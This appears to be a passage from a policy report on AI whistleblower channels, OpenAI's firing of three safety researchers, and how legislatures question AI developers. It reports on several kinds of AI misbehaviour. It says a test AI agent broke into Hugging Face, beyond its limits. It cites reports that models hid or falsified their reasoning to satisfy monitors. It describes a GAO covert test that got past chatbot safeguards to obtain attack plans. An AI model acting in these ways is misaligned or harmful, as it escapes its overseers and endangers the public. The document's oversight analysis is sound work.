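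A company that accepts only the kinds of reports the statute lists will miss many concerns. An evaluator who found that a model could help someone attack a small-town water plant and harm 20 people would have nowhere to send her report, because the number of victims falls below the statute's threshold. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* points to another omission, the catastrophic risks of lawful federal activity. It is safer to accept any honest concern from anyone who works on the models, including contractors, and sort the reports afterwards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, includes a question on whether a company's policy explicitly covers credible safety concerns that may not break any specific policy.

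The intake form should ask which model is involved, what the person saw, who else knows, and whether a release date makes the matter urgent. It should also ask where the evidence is stored and tell people not to attach it, because a test transcript that would help an attacker is safer left there than sent to a complaints mailbox.

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and keeps the name secret. An anonymous report has no name on it, and SB 53 requires companies to accept this kind. The act also requires companies to give the reporter monthly updates, which they can't do through a telephone line that only records a single message. The usual solution is a web mailbox that issues a case number and a passphrase, so the reporter can return to read and answer questions without identifying herself.

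Withholding a whistleblower's name offers little protection if only four people saw the test result. If an investigator asks about that result the next morning, the manager can narrow the source to those four. A careful investigator would request all recent test results for several models, or wait for a scheduled audit if the danger allows it. The company should also forbid managers from trying to identify the whistleblower, and treat any attempt as misconduct.

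### Triage, feedback and escalation

The person who then decides how serious the report is and who will investigate it should be outside the reporter's management chain and outside any team whose release the report might delay. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, from a letter by members of Congress who cite *The New York Times*. If it is accurate, the warning went to people who could have acted on it but also had a deadline to meet.

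The traditional alternative is the company's lawyers, who have their own conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person reporting. An office that answers to independent directors would be a better choice, provided it has technical staff and a budget. One answer in the Future of Life Institute survey describes a suitable standard, under which the office can open investigations on its own initiative, including into senior managers, and can hire outside experts without anyone's approval.

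*Feedback* keeps a concern inside the company long enough for someone to deal with it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, reviewed past cases from AI and the wider technology industry. In most of them, people raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside only after that failed. The sample is skewed, because concerns that companies quietly fix rarely become known cases, but it suggests that an employee who hears nothing will eventually tell someone else. The EU directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. California's act requires monthly updates, which is quicker but still too slow for a model that goes on sale in two weeks. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. A company could promise to make a first decision on a report before releasing any model the report names.

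SB 53 also requires companies to share reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter. Mondaq's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* notes an exception for anyone the report implicates. The exception is necessary but narrow, because an accused chief executive's deputies may still see the report. A quarter is also longer than the six or seven weeks that passed between the first signs of trouble at OpenAI in late May and the break-in on 11 July. Urgent reports should go to an independent director the same day.

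Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches. In it, Anthropic also promised a way to reach the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. The rule is sensible, but sending other reports to the officer by default is awkward, because many of them will at least indirectly criticise a decision the officer helped to make.

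The office should log when each report arrived, what it alleged, who decided what to do, why, and when the reporter heard back. It should keep rejected reports too, because three weak complaints about the same safeguard may add up to a strong one. It should keep names in a separate file that very few people can open. A dated log also establishes when a company learned of an incident, and so when SB 53's reporting deadline begins. For that reason, company lawyers may prefer to write little down, so regulators should require the log.

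Government offices that receive reports need most of the same things, especially technical knowledge. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* urges California to give its Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services access to specialists who can evaluate catastrophic risks. Without them, a state lawyer who receives an evaluator's test log may have to ask the developer what it means. AIWI has also offered insiders a service called Third Opinion, which lets them ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential material.

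### What employees know about these channels

At the end of July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, and reported that five of the six companies it was targeting had not published theirs. The campaign's organisers noted that the sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the outcry over its exit agreements, and that none of the major companies published figures on what their channels achieved. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), from the same month, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to its own employees. The Chinese company Zhipu AI declined to answer. Anthropic published its policy later.

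xAI's reason is weak. Outsiders can't use the policy, but they can tell whether it sends complaints about the chief executive to the chief executive. Job applicants would also want to know. Publication proves little by itself, however, and AIWI is clear that its own ratings assess only how open companies are about their policies, because nobody can judge a system that outsiders cannot see.

AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many do not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". AIWI did not say how many interviews it held or how many people said this, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually dissatisfied. It has set up a survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, which should give firmer evidence.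 Since January 2026, SB 53 has required employers to give covered employees written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it. This deals with staff not knowing their rights, but their trust will depend on whether they see earlier reports lead to anything, so companies should at least tell them how many reports arrived, how many proved justified and how long each took.

### Evidence from other industries

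Some corporate hotlines do not work. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about four kinds of misconduct. At about a fifth of the companies, he met an obstacle to reporting, such as a misdirected telephone line or an email address that bounced. These faults would have been easy to fix, but apparently nobody had checked for them. An AI company could ask an outsider to file a test report every few months and time the response.

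More reports through a working channel can be a good sign, though managers may take them as bad news. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports from American public companies. Companies whose employees used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years, according to their summary in the *Harvard Business Review*. The study was not an experiment, and well-run companies may inspire both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Even so, directors should be concerned if a developer boasts of receiving no safety reports.

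*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to whoever first exposed them. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In health care, informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, a reward that does not exist in frontier AI. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries.

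In 82% of the cases where the researchers could name the employee, that person alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. Beri and Baker (2026) examined about 30 past whistleblowers for lessons about AI and found that four of them, or 13%, had received death threats. Both samples consist of people whose stories became public, so they probably overstate the danger to someone who makes a routine internal report. Surveys of ordinary employees don't help much in correcting for this. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that the share of people who said they suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct was 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, but it is very unlikely that American workplaces changed that much in three years.

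Employees who complain to the government about retaliation have had poor odds of winning. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Richard Moberly (2007) studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protection. Labor Department investigators found for the employee in 3.6% of the complaints they decided, and administrative judges did so in 6.5% of appeals. Many employees lost on legal questions, such as whether the act covered their employer or whether they had missed the deadline, before anyone weighed the evidence of retaliation. Some of the complaints were surely weak, and other employees got something through a settlement. The figures are also two decades old, but they are relevant because Grassley's bill would have AI employees take their complaints to the same department.

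### Making a report

An employee who sees a danger should therefore prepare as though she will one day have to prove what she did. These steps apply in most places, though a lawyer should check them against the local law before she sends anything:

1. Write a dated note of what she saw, and separate it from what she infers.
2. Identify the evidence by file name or test number, without copying it. Taking documents home gives the company an independent reason to dismiss her.
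3. Find out which recipients the law protects, and whether the danger meets its definition.
4. Use a personal device and an account the company doesn't manage, unless the company's own channel requires otherwise.
5. Report in writing and keep the receipt or case number, because a conversation in a corridor is hard to prove.
6. Decide in advance how long to wait, and where to go next.

The fifth step conflicts with staying anonymous. If the company does not know who reported, she will struggle to prove that it punished her for reporting. If she leaves a sealed statement with her lawyer on the day she reports, she can stay anonymous and still prove later that the report was hers. The company may still argue that it could not have retaliated against someone it had not identified.

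Employees who work with outside reviewers routinely tell outsiders about risks, so they need to know exactly what they may share. They should ask for permission in writing, even when that feels slow and officious in an emergency.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and he was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni evaluated models for misalignment and worked on the same investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint from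 *The Wall Street Journal*, says they fought to keep the workings of AI visible and to let outsiders examine them.

The trouble seems to have begun on 1 September, when *The Information* published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the *Journal*'s investigation, OpenAI set out to find the source of the leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Some of the chats with him had disappearing messages turned on.

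OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and did not name the violations. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

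The researchers describe three separate cases. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni said he lost his job for talking too much to outside safety organisations.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave fuller answers on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for *The Information* and said the article had damaged their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to AI designs that people cannot monitor. They wrote that Korbak had followed OpenAI's existing policies while the company was still devising rules for an unprecedented investigation, and that Balesni had consulted his managers, coordinated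 with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang, they wrote, had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter also mentions a rumour that the three had shared a board-level memo. They said nobody at OpenAI had ever put this allegation to them, and that it was based on a mistake. They asked the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

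Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three for how they handled information, and that at least two of them had regular contact with outsiders as part of their jobs. Balesni says he gave edited material to people outside the company, so the dispute over him is about whether the edits were sufficient and whether he had permission. Wang admits opening the email but says it was an accident.

No outsider has seen the Signal messages, and some of them may no longer exist. OpenAI has not published the rules it says the three broke, and the source of *The Information*'s article has not come forward. It is also unclear whether the company found real evidence that any of them had leaked a model design, or started with that suspicion and then dismissed them for something smaller. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom.

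### Retaliation or enforcement

OpenAI had reason to take leaks seriously. A few weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. An AI company that ignored an unexplained leak about its newest model would be careless, and anyone who is dismissed can claim to be a whistleblower. But a company that wanted to silence its safety staff would also cite concern about leaks. It would easily find plausible breaches, because people whose work involves talking to outsiders about secret systems are bound to say something that a strict reading of the rules forbids.

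A person leaking secrets would use disappearing messages, but so would a cautious researcher who didn't want a stolen phone to expose months of conversation. Using them also destroys the record that might have cleared an innocent person.

| Question | What retaliation would look like | What enforcement would look like | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a clear rule exist beforehand? | The rule was vague or newer than the conduct | Staff had a written rule and understood it | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say it was still writing some of them |
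| Did the information matter? | It was harmless, or managers had approved sharing it | It was secret, and nobody had approved | The researchers deny sharing confidential information; OpenAI has given no details |
| Did colleagues who did the same keep their jobs? | Yes, if they had raised no concerns | No | Unknown |
| Could the accused answer every allegation? | No | Yes, before the decision | They say nobody asked them about the memo |
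| Who made the decision? | Managers whom the concerns had embarrassed | Someone with nothing at stake | Unclear |

The researchers' account is more detailed, and OpenAI could disprove parts of it if they were false. That favours the researchers slightly, but OpenAI's silence is weak evidence because employment lawyers routinely advise companies not to comment on staff. Both explanations may be partly true, since OpenAI could have found a real breach and punished it more harshly because it saw the three researchers as troublesome. That mixed motive could satisfy the contributing-factor test in SB 53 and Grassley's bill, but neither measure covers disclosures to an outside safety group.

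In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

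OpenAI could have made the difference clear without publishing any secrets. Before the investigation of the break-in started, it could have given each employee who dealt with METR a short written list of what they could share, how they could share it, and who could approve exceptions. It could also have set a rule on whether disappearing messages were allowed for such work. A log of what went to outsiders would then have settled much of the argument about Korbak and Balesni.

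Once the company suspected a breach, it could have sent the three employees every allegation in writing and waited for their answers. An outside examiner could have searched the phones for agreed names and dates. A company's own security team should not read an employee's Signal messages freely, because it may find legally protected conversations with a lawyer or a regulator, and other employees will assume that it found some.

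The most useful safeguard is to require independent directors to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with outside reviewers. The directors would ask whether the company had dismissed anyone else for the same conduct. A retired judge or similar outsider could then read the file in confidence and publish answers to a few questions, including whether a written rule existed and whether secret information left the company. OpenAI could still commission such a review, but Korbak and the other two researchers would need a say in choosing the reviewer. They have no more reason to trust a reviewer picked by OpenAI than the public has to trust an auditor picked by the developer.

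The dismissals have probably already made the company's other channels less useful. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with were now afraid to speak. They had an interest in saying so, but fear would be a natural reaction. An employee cannot see the confidential file either, so it is safest for her to assume the worst.

### Resigning, signing and talking to the press

People who do not trust official channels can raise a concern in other ways, such as resigning publicly. Joe Benton, Josh Engels and David Robinson did so in autumn 2026. Resignation is believable because giving up a well-paid job over a danger shows that the belief is sincere, though not that it is correct. A named person can also answer questions from journalists and legislators. However, the duty to keep secrets continues after the job ends, so the public often hears a conclusion without the evidence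 behind it. The person also loses access to the company and cannot say whether it later fixed the problem. If a company's most worried employees keep leaving, fewer people will be there to object next time.

Staff can also speak together while keeping their jobs. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on the speed of AI development. A company can't easily dismiss that many people, but a statement that so many can sign has to be general, so a petition would have been a poor way to report what one team saw its agents doing in May.

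People can be more specific when they speak to journalists anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. They also said that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy monitors. SB 53's confidential summaries would not have made this public.

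In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company addressed the claim about what the models had done in tests, but the article elicited more information than many formal requests have.

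Readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of sources they can't identify. Two dozen sources are much better than one, though some worked outside the companies. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. No forum can question an anonymous source or ask for the test results. The source has little legal protection and may be easy to trace.

A leak can also harm people other than the source. Whoever spoke to *The Information* about Astra set off the search that ended with OpenAI examining three colleagues' phones. If the three are telling the truth, they lost their jobs after an investigation into someone else's leak, and the article set back their attempt to solve the problem it described. Before a detail is published, the journalist or the source can reduce this danger by checking how many people know it. The source is usually in a better position to know.

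## Preparing and running a legislative hearing

Nobody can question an anonymous source in a newspaper, but a legislative committee can question a named witness, demand the documents behind an answer and come back to it a year later. Most of the useful work happens before the witness sits down. Members who begin with the hearing tend to learn only what the company has already decided to tell them. A thorough inquiry goes through roughly these steps, though committees often skip or repeat some:

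| Step | What the committee gets | The main choice |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Written answers, if the company cooperates | Broad or narrow questions |
| Document request | Records that staff made before they expected scrutiny | Which people, subjects and dates |
| Audit by the legislature's own watchdog | Evidence that the company did not select | Announced or covert |
| Staff interview | Detail, and the names of people who know more | Engineers or executives; informal or transcribed |
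| Subpoena | A legal duty to appear or hand over records | Threaten it or issue it |
| Hearing | Testimony on the record | Which witnesses; open, closed or classified |
| Report | Findings and recommendations | How much evidence to publish |
| Follow-up | Knowledge of whether anyone acted | Who checks, and when |

### Letters and document requests

A letter needs no vote, so it is usually the first step. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, senators from both parties sent the company separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of them, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, set 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October. The Senate subcommittee he chairs held its hearing on 30 September, so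 unless OpenAI replied early, senators questioned witnesses without the company's answers. Two or three weeks between the deadline and the hearing would have let staff compare the answers with METR's findings and write again about whatever was missing.

The 29 October letter from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, contained 11 sets of questions. The signatories asked about the three dismissed researchers and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the signatories asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI answered by the 13 November deadline. The signatories could not compel an answer because they belonged to the minority party, which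 cannot issue a subpoena by itself.

Casar had written to OpenAI before. According to Constantin, the company's reply of 31 August left out the warnings about poor monitoring that two employees had reportedly given executives. An open question such as "what went wrong?" allows this kind of omission because the company decides what to include. Casar could have made a narrower request for a list of every written warning about the monitoring of models under test that any employee sent to an executive between 1 January and 11 July, with its date and recipient. The company's lawyers would know that leaving out a warning would make the list false.

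A document request should be just as narrow. For the Hugging Face break-in, a committee could ask for the security alert of 27 June, the messages in which on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and the approval to resume testing on 7 July. Committee staff could read these in a few days. A request for "all documents relating to safety" could produce a million pages and a long dispute over scope.

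The first letter should also tell the company to preserve its records. OpenAI had deactivated the model that did most of the damage before METR's investigators could question it, and some researchers' messages were set to delete automatically. Companies will object that their records contain trade secrets. Trade secrets do not entitle them to refuse Congress, but a committee can reasonably agree to have its staff read the most dangerous material on the company's premises.

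### A covert test by the legislature's watchdog

Letters and document requests rely on records the company holds, but a legislature with its own auditors can also collect evidence independently. For example, Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to find out how people could misuse commercial AI.

In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the platforms produced information for building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced information for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The plans included targets, timing and methods, and each took under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, such as by refusing, removing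 information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

The information was not new, but GAO was concerned that AI assembled it in hours when a person might need weeks or months. The plans also had faults. One had roads in the wrong place, and in another, high walls would have hidden the targets (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). The test is good evidence that a determined person could defeat the safeguards of all four platforms. It does not show which company has the best safeguards, because the platforms did not all get the same task and GAO's table labels them only A to D.

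Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, but said it could not verify the findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

Google's reply is the easiest to check, because GAO could repeat the test on current models. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks. Before that hearing, she should ask GAO to repeat the test and to tell the committee privately which platform was which. At the hearing, she could ask each company whether its staff noticed the investigators' requests at the time and, if it suspended an account for asking how to bomb a crowd, whether it told anyone.

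Outside reviewers can rarely test a company without its knowledge. METR had to negotiate its questions and access with OpenAI, whereas GAO needed only to use public products as any customer could. Such covert testing can't cover unreleased models, so it can only supplement document requests.

### Interviews, subpoenas and oaths

Committee staff usually interview people in private before a hearing. They can spend a whole day with an engineer, working through technical details and learning who made a decision. An engineer answering the same questions on television would be more cautious, and might be publicly blamed for a mistake her managers made. It is usually better to interview engineers privately and question their managers in public.

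A committee normally asks for cooperation first. If that fails, it threatens a *subpoena*, a legal order to testify or hand over records, and the threat is often enough. CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify* reports that Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, agreed to closed-door questioning after House Republicans threatened to subpoena him. He sat for a transcribed interview with three House committees on 1 December 2026. *‘The American people need answers’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel was due the next day.

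An interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang lasted 12 hours and left lawmakers frustrated, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Expected to Testify for Third Time* (2026) gives 10 December as the date of a classified session with the House Intelligence Committee. According to another headline on the site, Huang said he did not know more than 200 times. A subpoena can force a witness to appear, but he may still not remember the answer. "I don't know" is also a safe answer, because proving it false takes evidence of what he knew. Members who already have an email with the witness's name on it can ask him about it.

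Whether a witness is sworn in, the question raised in *Will Nvidia's Jensen Huang be sworn in during Congress testimony?* (Combs, 2026), matters less than it seems. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury, but knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation is a federal crime even without an oath, with the same maximum of five years in prison. An oath mainly adds solemnity and removes any later argument about whether the witness understood how serious the occasion was.

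Defying a congressional subpoena can bring up to a year in prison for contempt, but only if the Justice Department prosecutes, and its leaders answer to the president. On 29 September, President Trump had lunch with several AI and technology executives. When a reporter asked why they should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). A committee in a dispute with one of their companies could not count on a prosecution.

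The Senate can instead ask a court to order a private witness to comply. It voted 96 to 0 to do this in 2016 against Carl Ferrer, the head of Backpage, a classified-advertising site that sex traffickers used. The documents he had to hand over showed that Backpage had edited advertisements before publishing them, deleting words that pointed to the sale of children. The company closed its adult section in January 2017, hours after a Senate subcommittee published these findings. Its executives refused to answer questions at the hearing the next day, but by then the subcommittee hardly needed their answers. The inquiry took well over a year, though, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

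### Witnesses in another country

A legislature outside the United States has more difficulty compelling testimony, because the people who run most frontier developers live outside its jurisdiction. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a British House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. Commons committees can call for witnesses and documents, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666.

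The committee obtained documents instead. Its chairman, Damian Collins, learned that Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook in California, was visiting London with internal Facebook papers from the lawsuit. A parliamentary official took an order for the papers to Kramer's hotel, and he handed them over after being warned that he could be fined or imprisoned. The committee published about 250 pages that December. It had relied on luck as much as procedure, and the seizure was controversial because a California court had sealed the papers. But the papers were probably more informative than Zuckerberg's testimony would have been.

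Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, also ignored a summons from a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2019. Members questioned two less senior Facebook employees, who sat next to the empty chairs. Canada's House of Commons has more power over people in the country. In April 2024 it ordered Kristian Firth, a contractor who had avoided a committee's questions about a government travel app, to stand at the bar of the chamber. The Speaker reprimanded him and members questioned him. No private citizen had been treated this way for more than a century.

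American developers can send local policy staff to a hearing abroad who know little about how a model behaved in a test in San Francisco. The committee can at least ask beforehand what the witness has read and whom they can call during a break. Britain is in a stronger position with Google DeepMind, because the company's headquarters and many of its leaders are in London.

### Executives, policy staff and former insiders

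In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. IBM's chief privacy officer and the AI critic Gary Marcus testified with him. The senators were friendly, and one asked Altman whether he would like to run the agency. They spent much of the session discussing what the law should be and little of it asking how OpenAI had tested its models.

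That September Hawley and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published an outline of a licensing law, but Congress never passed one. A separate bipartisan Senate group issued a report in 2024, which had "little follow up", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He was entitled to change his mind, but his reversal shows that a committee gains little from an executive's opinions, because they don't commit the company to anything.

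The subcommittee's September 2024 hearing was better because it dealt more with facts. Its witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems. Investigators could check that claim. Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill, introduced eight months later, covered reports of such security lapses. The hearing may have influenced that clause, although Grassley was already pressing OpenAI before the hearing.

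Former insiders attracted much more attention in autumn 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's reply may be the more valuable evidence, because he still worked at Anthropic and had reason to be discreet.

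On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI, and that human extinction could follow. He blamed a startup mindset in which companies break things and fix them later (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026)). The forecast is sincere, but no council member can test it. Members could begin to check his claim about company culture by asking which safeguard he had seen a team skip, in which month, and who else was in the room. A duty of secrecy presumably covers some of what he knows, so the council was sensible to offer to hear insiders confidentially (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026)).

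Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to the hearing. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy specialists. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after warnings of a subpoena, while Meta had committed earlier. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded to its requests. The company answered the subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

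A committee can avoid being sent the wrong person by describing the witness it wants by function, such as "the manager who approved the resumption of testing on 7 July". It should also call officials, starting with those who run the federal testing arrangement. They can explain the testing standard in open session and discuss particular models in a classified session. Australian senators can regularly question officials at estimates hearings, which cover spending and administration. They could ask why the government waited 14 days to tell the public about the Medicare portal.

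Closed sessions are suited to discussing attack methods, unrepaired flaws and intelligence, and they let legislators ask basic questions without embarrassment. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senator arranged a briefing for 16 September with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, and others. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that a new House group of 26 members, seven of them Republicans, plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief lawmakers soon after incidents. These briefings are good preparation for a hearing but a poor substitute for one, because the public can't compare what a company said in private with what it does later.

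### Rewriting a vague question

A small change in a question's wording can reverse the answer. In September 2024, an Australian Senate committee questioned Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's privacy director, about training AI on people's posts. One senator asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts going back to 2007, and she said it had not. Senator David Shoebridge then put it to her that Meta had taken every public photo and text on Facebook and Instagram since 2007 unless the user had set it to private, and she replied, "Correct." She had no room to qualify her answer because he had named the products, the period and the only exception.

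At the New York hearing, by contrast, Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", without specifying whose AI, which catastrophe or what period. None of the companies gave a figure (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, replied that she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. She added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that they could keep them under human control.

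Menin called the answer "flippant at best". That was a little unfair, because any single percentage would have been a guess. It was also a missed opportunity, since Dwyer had just offered a standard that her own company could be measured against. Menin could have put her question aside and asked these instead:

| Question | What the answer would give the council |
|---|---|
| Does OpenAI write down its case for human control before it starts training a model? | Either a document to request or an admission that the standard has none behind it |
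| Did a written case exist for the internal model that broke into Hugging Face, before that test began? | A fact about one model, which the council can later check |
| Who approved it, and on what date? | A person and a date |
| After the alert of 27 June, which manager was responsible for deciding whether the test went on? | The next witness |
| Which result, on which test, would make OpenAI stop training its next model? | A threshold, or an admission that none exists |
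| Who can order a stop, and when did that person last do so? | Evidence of whether the power is real |
| Will you send us these records by 19 October? | A promise with a date, or grounds for a subpoena |

Each question asks for one fact and builds on the previous answer. The second and fourth use details that OpenAI and METR had already published, so the witness would know that the council could recognise a wrong answer. Dwyer works on policy and might not know several of the answers. The follow-up to "I don't know" is always "Who at OpenAI does, and will that person speak to us?", so that the council learns whom to ask next. If she replied that something was confidential, the council could offer to hear it in private and ask her to state the reason on the record. She could still refuse, but everyone would see which fact she was withholding.

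Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against (NYC Public Advocate (2026)), a cleverer question than Menin's. A direct answer would reveal a preference the company would rather hide, but a practised witness can avoid giving one by saying that the company welcomes sensible rules. A duller but more informative approach would have been to read out five specific proposals and ask each company whether it supported or opposed each one.

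Time is the other obstacle. The hearing lasted ten hours and eight minutes, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, and its 106 speakers took 830 turns that averaged 44 seconds. No one can finish a sequence of seven questions if every member starts a new subject. The US House lets its committees give each side up to half an hour with a witness and have trained staff ask the questions. Elected members dislike giving up their turns, but a lawyer who has read the documents will usually learn more in 30 minutes than six members with five minutes each.

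### The report and what happens afterwards

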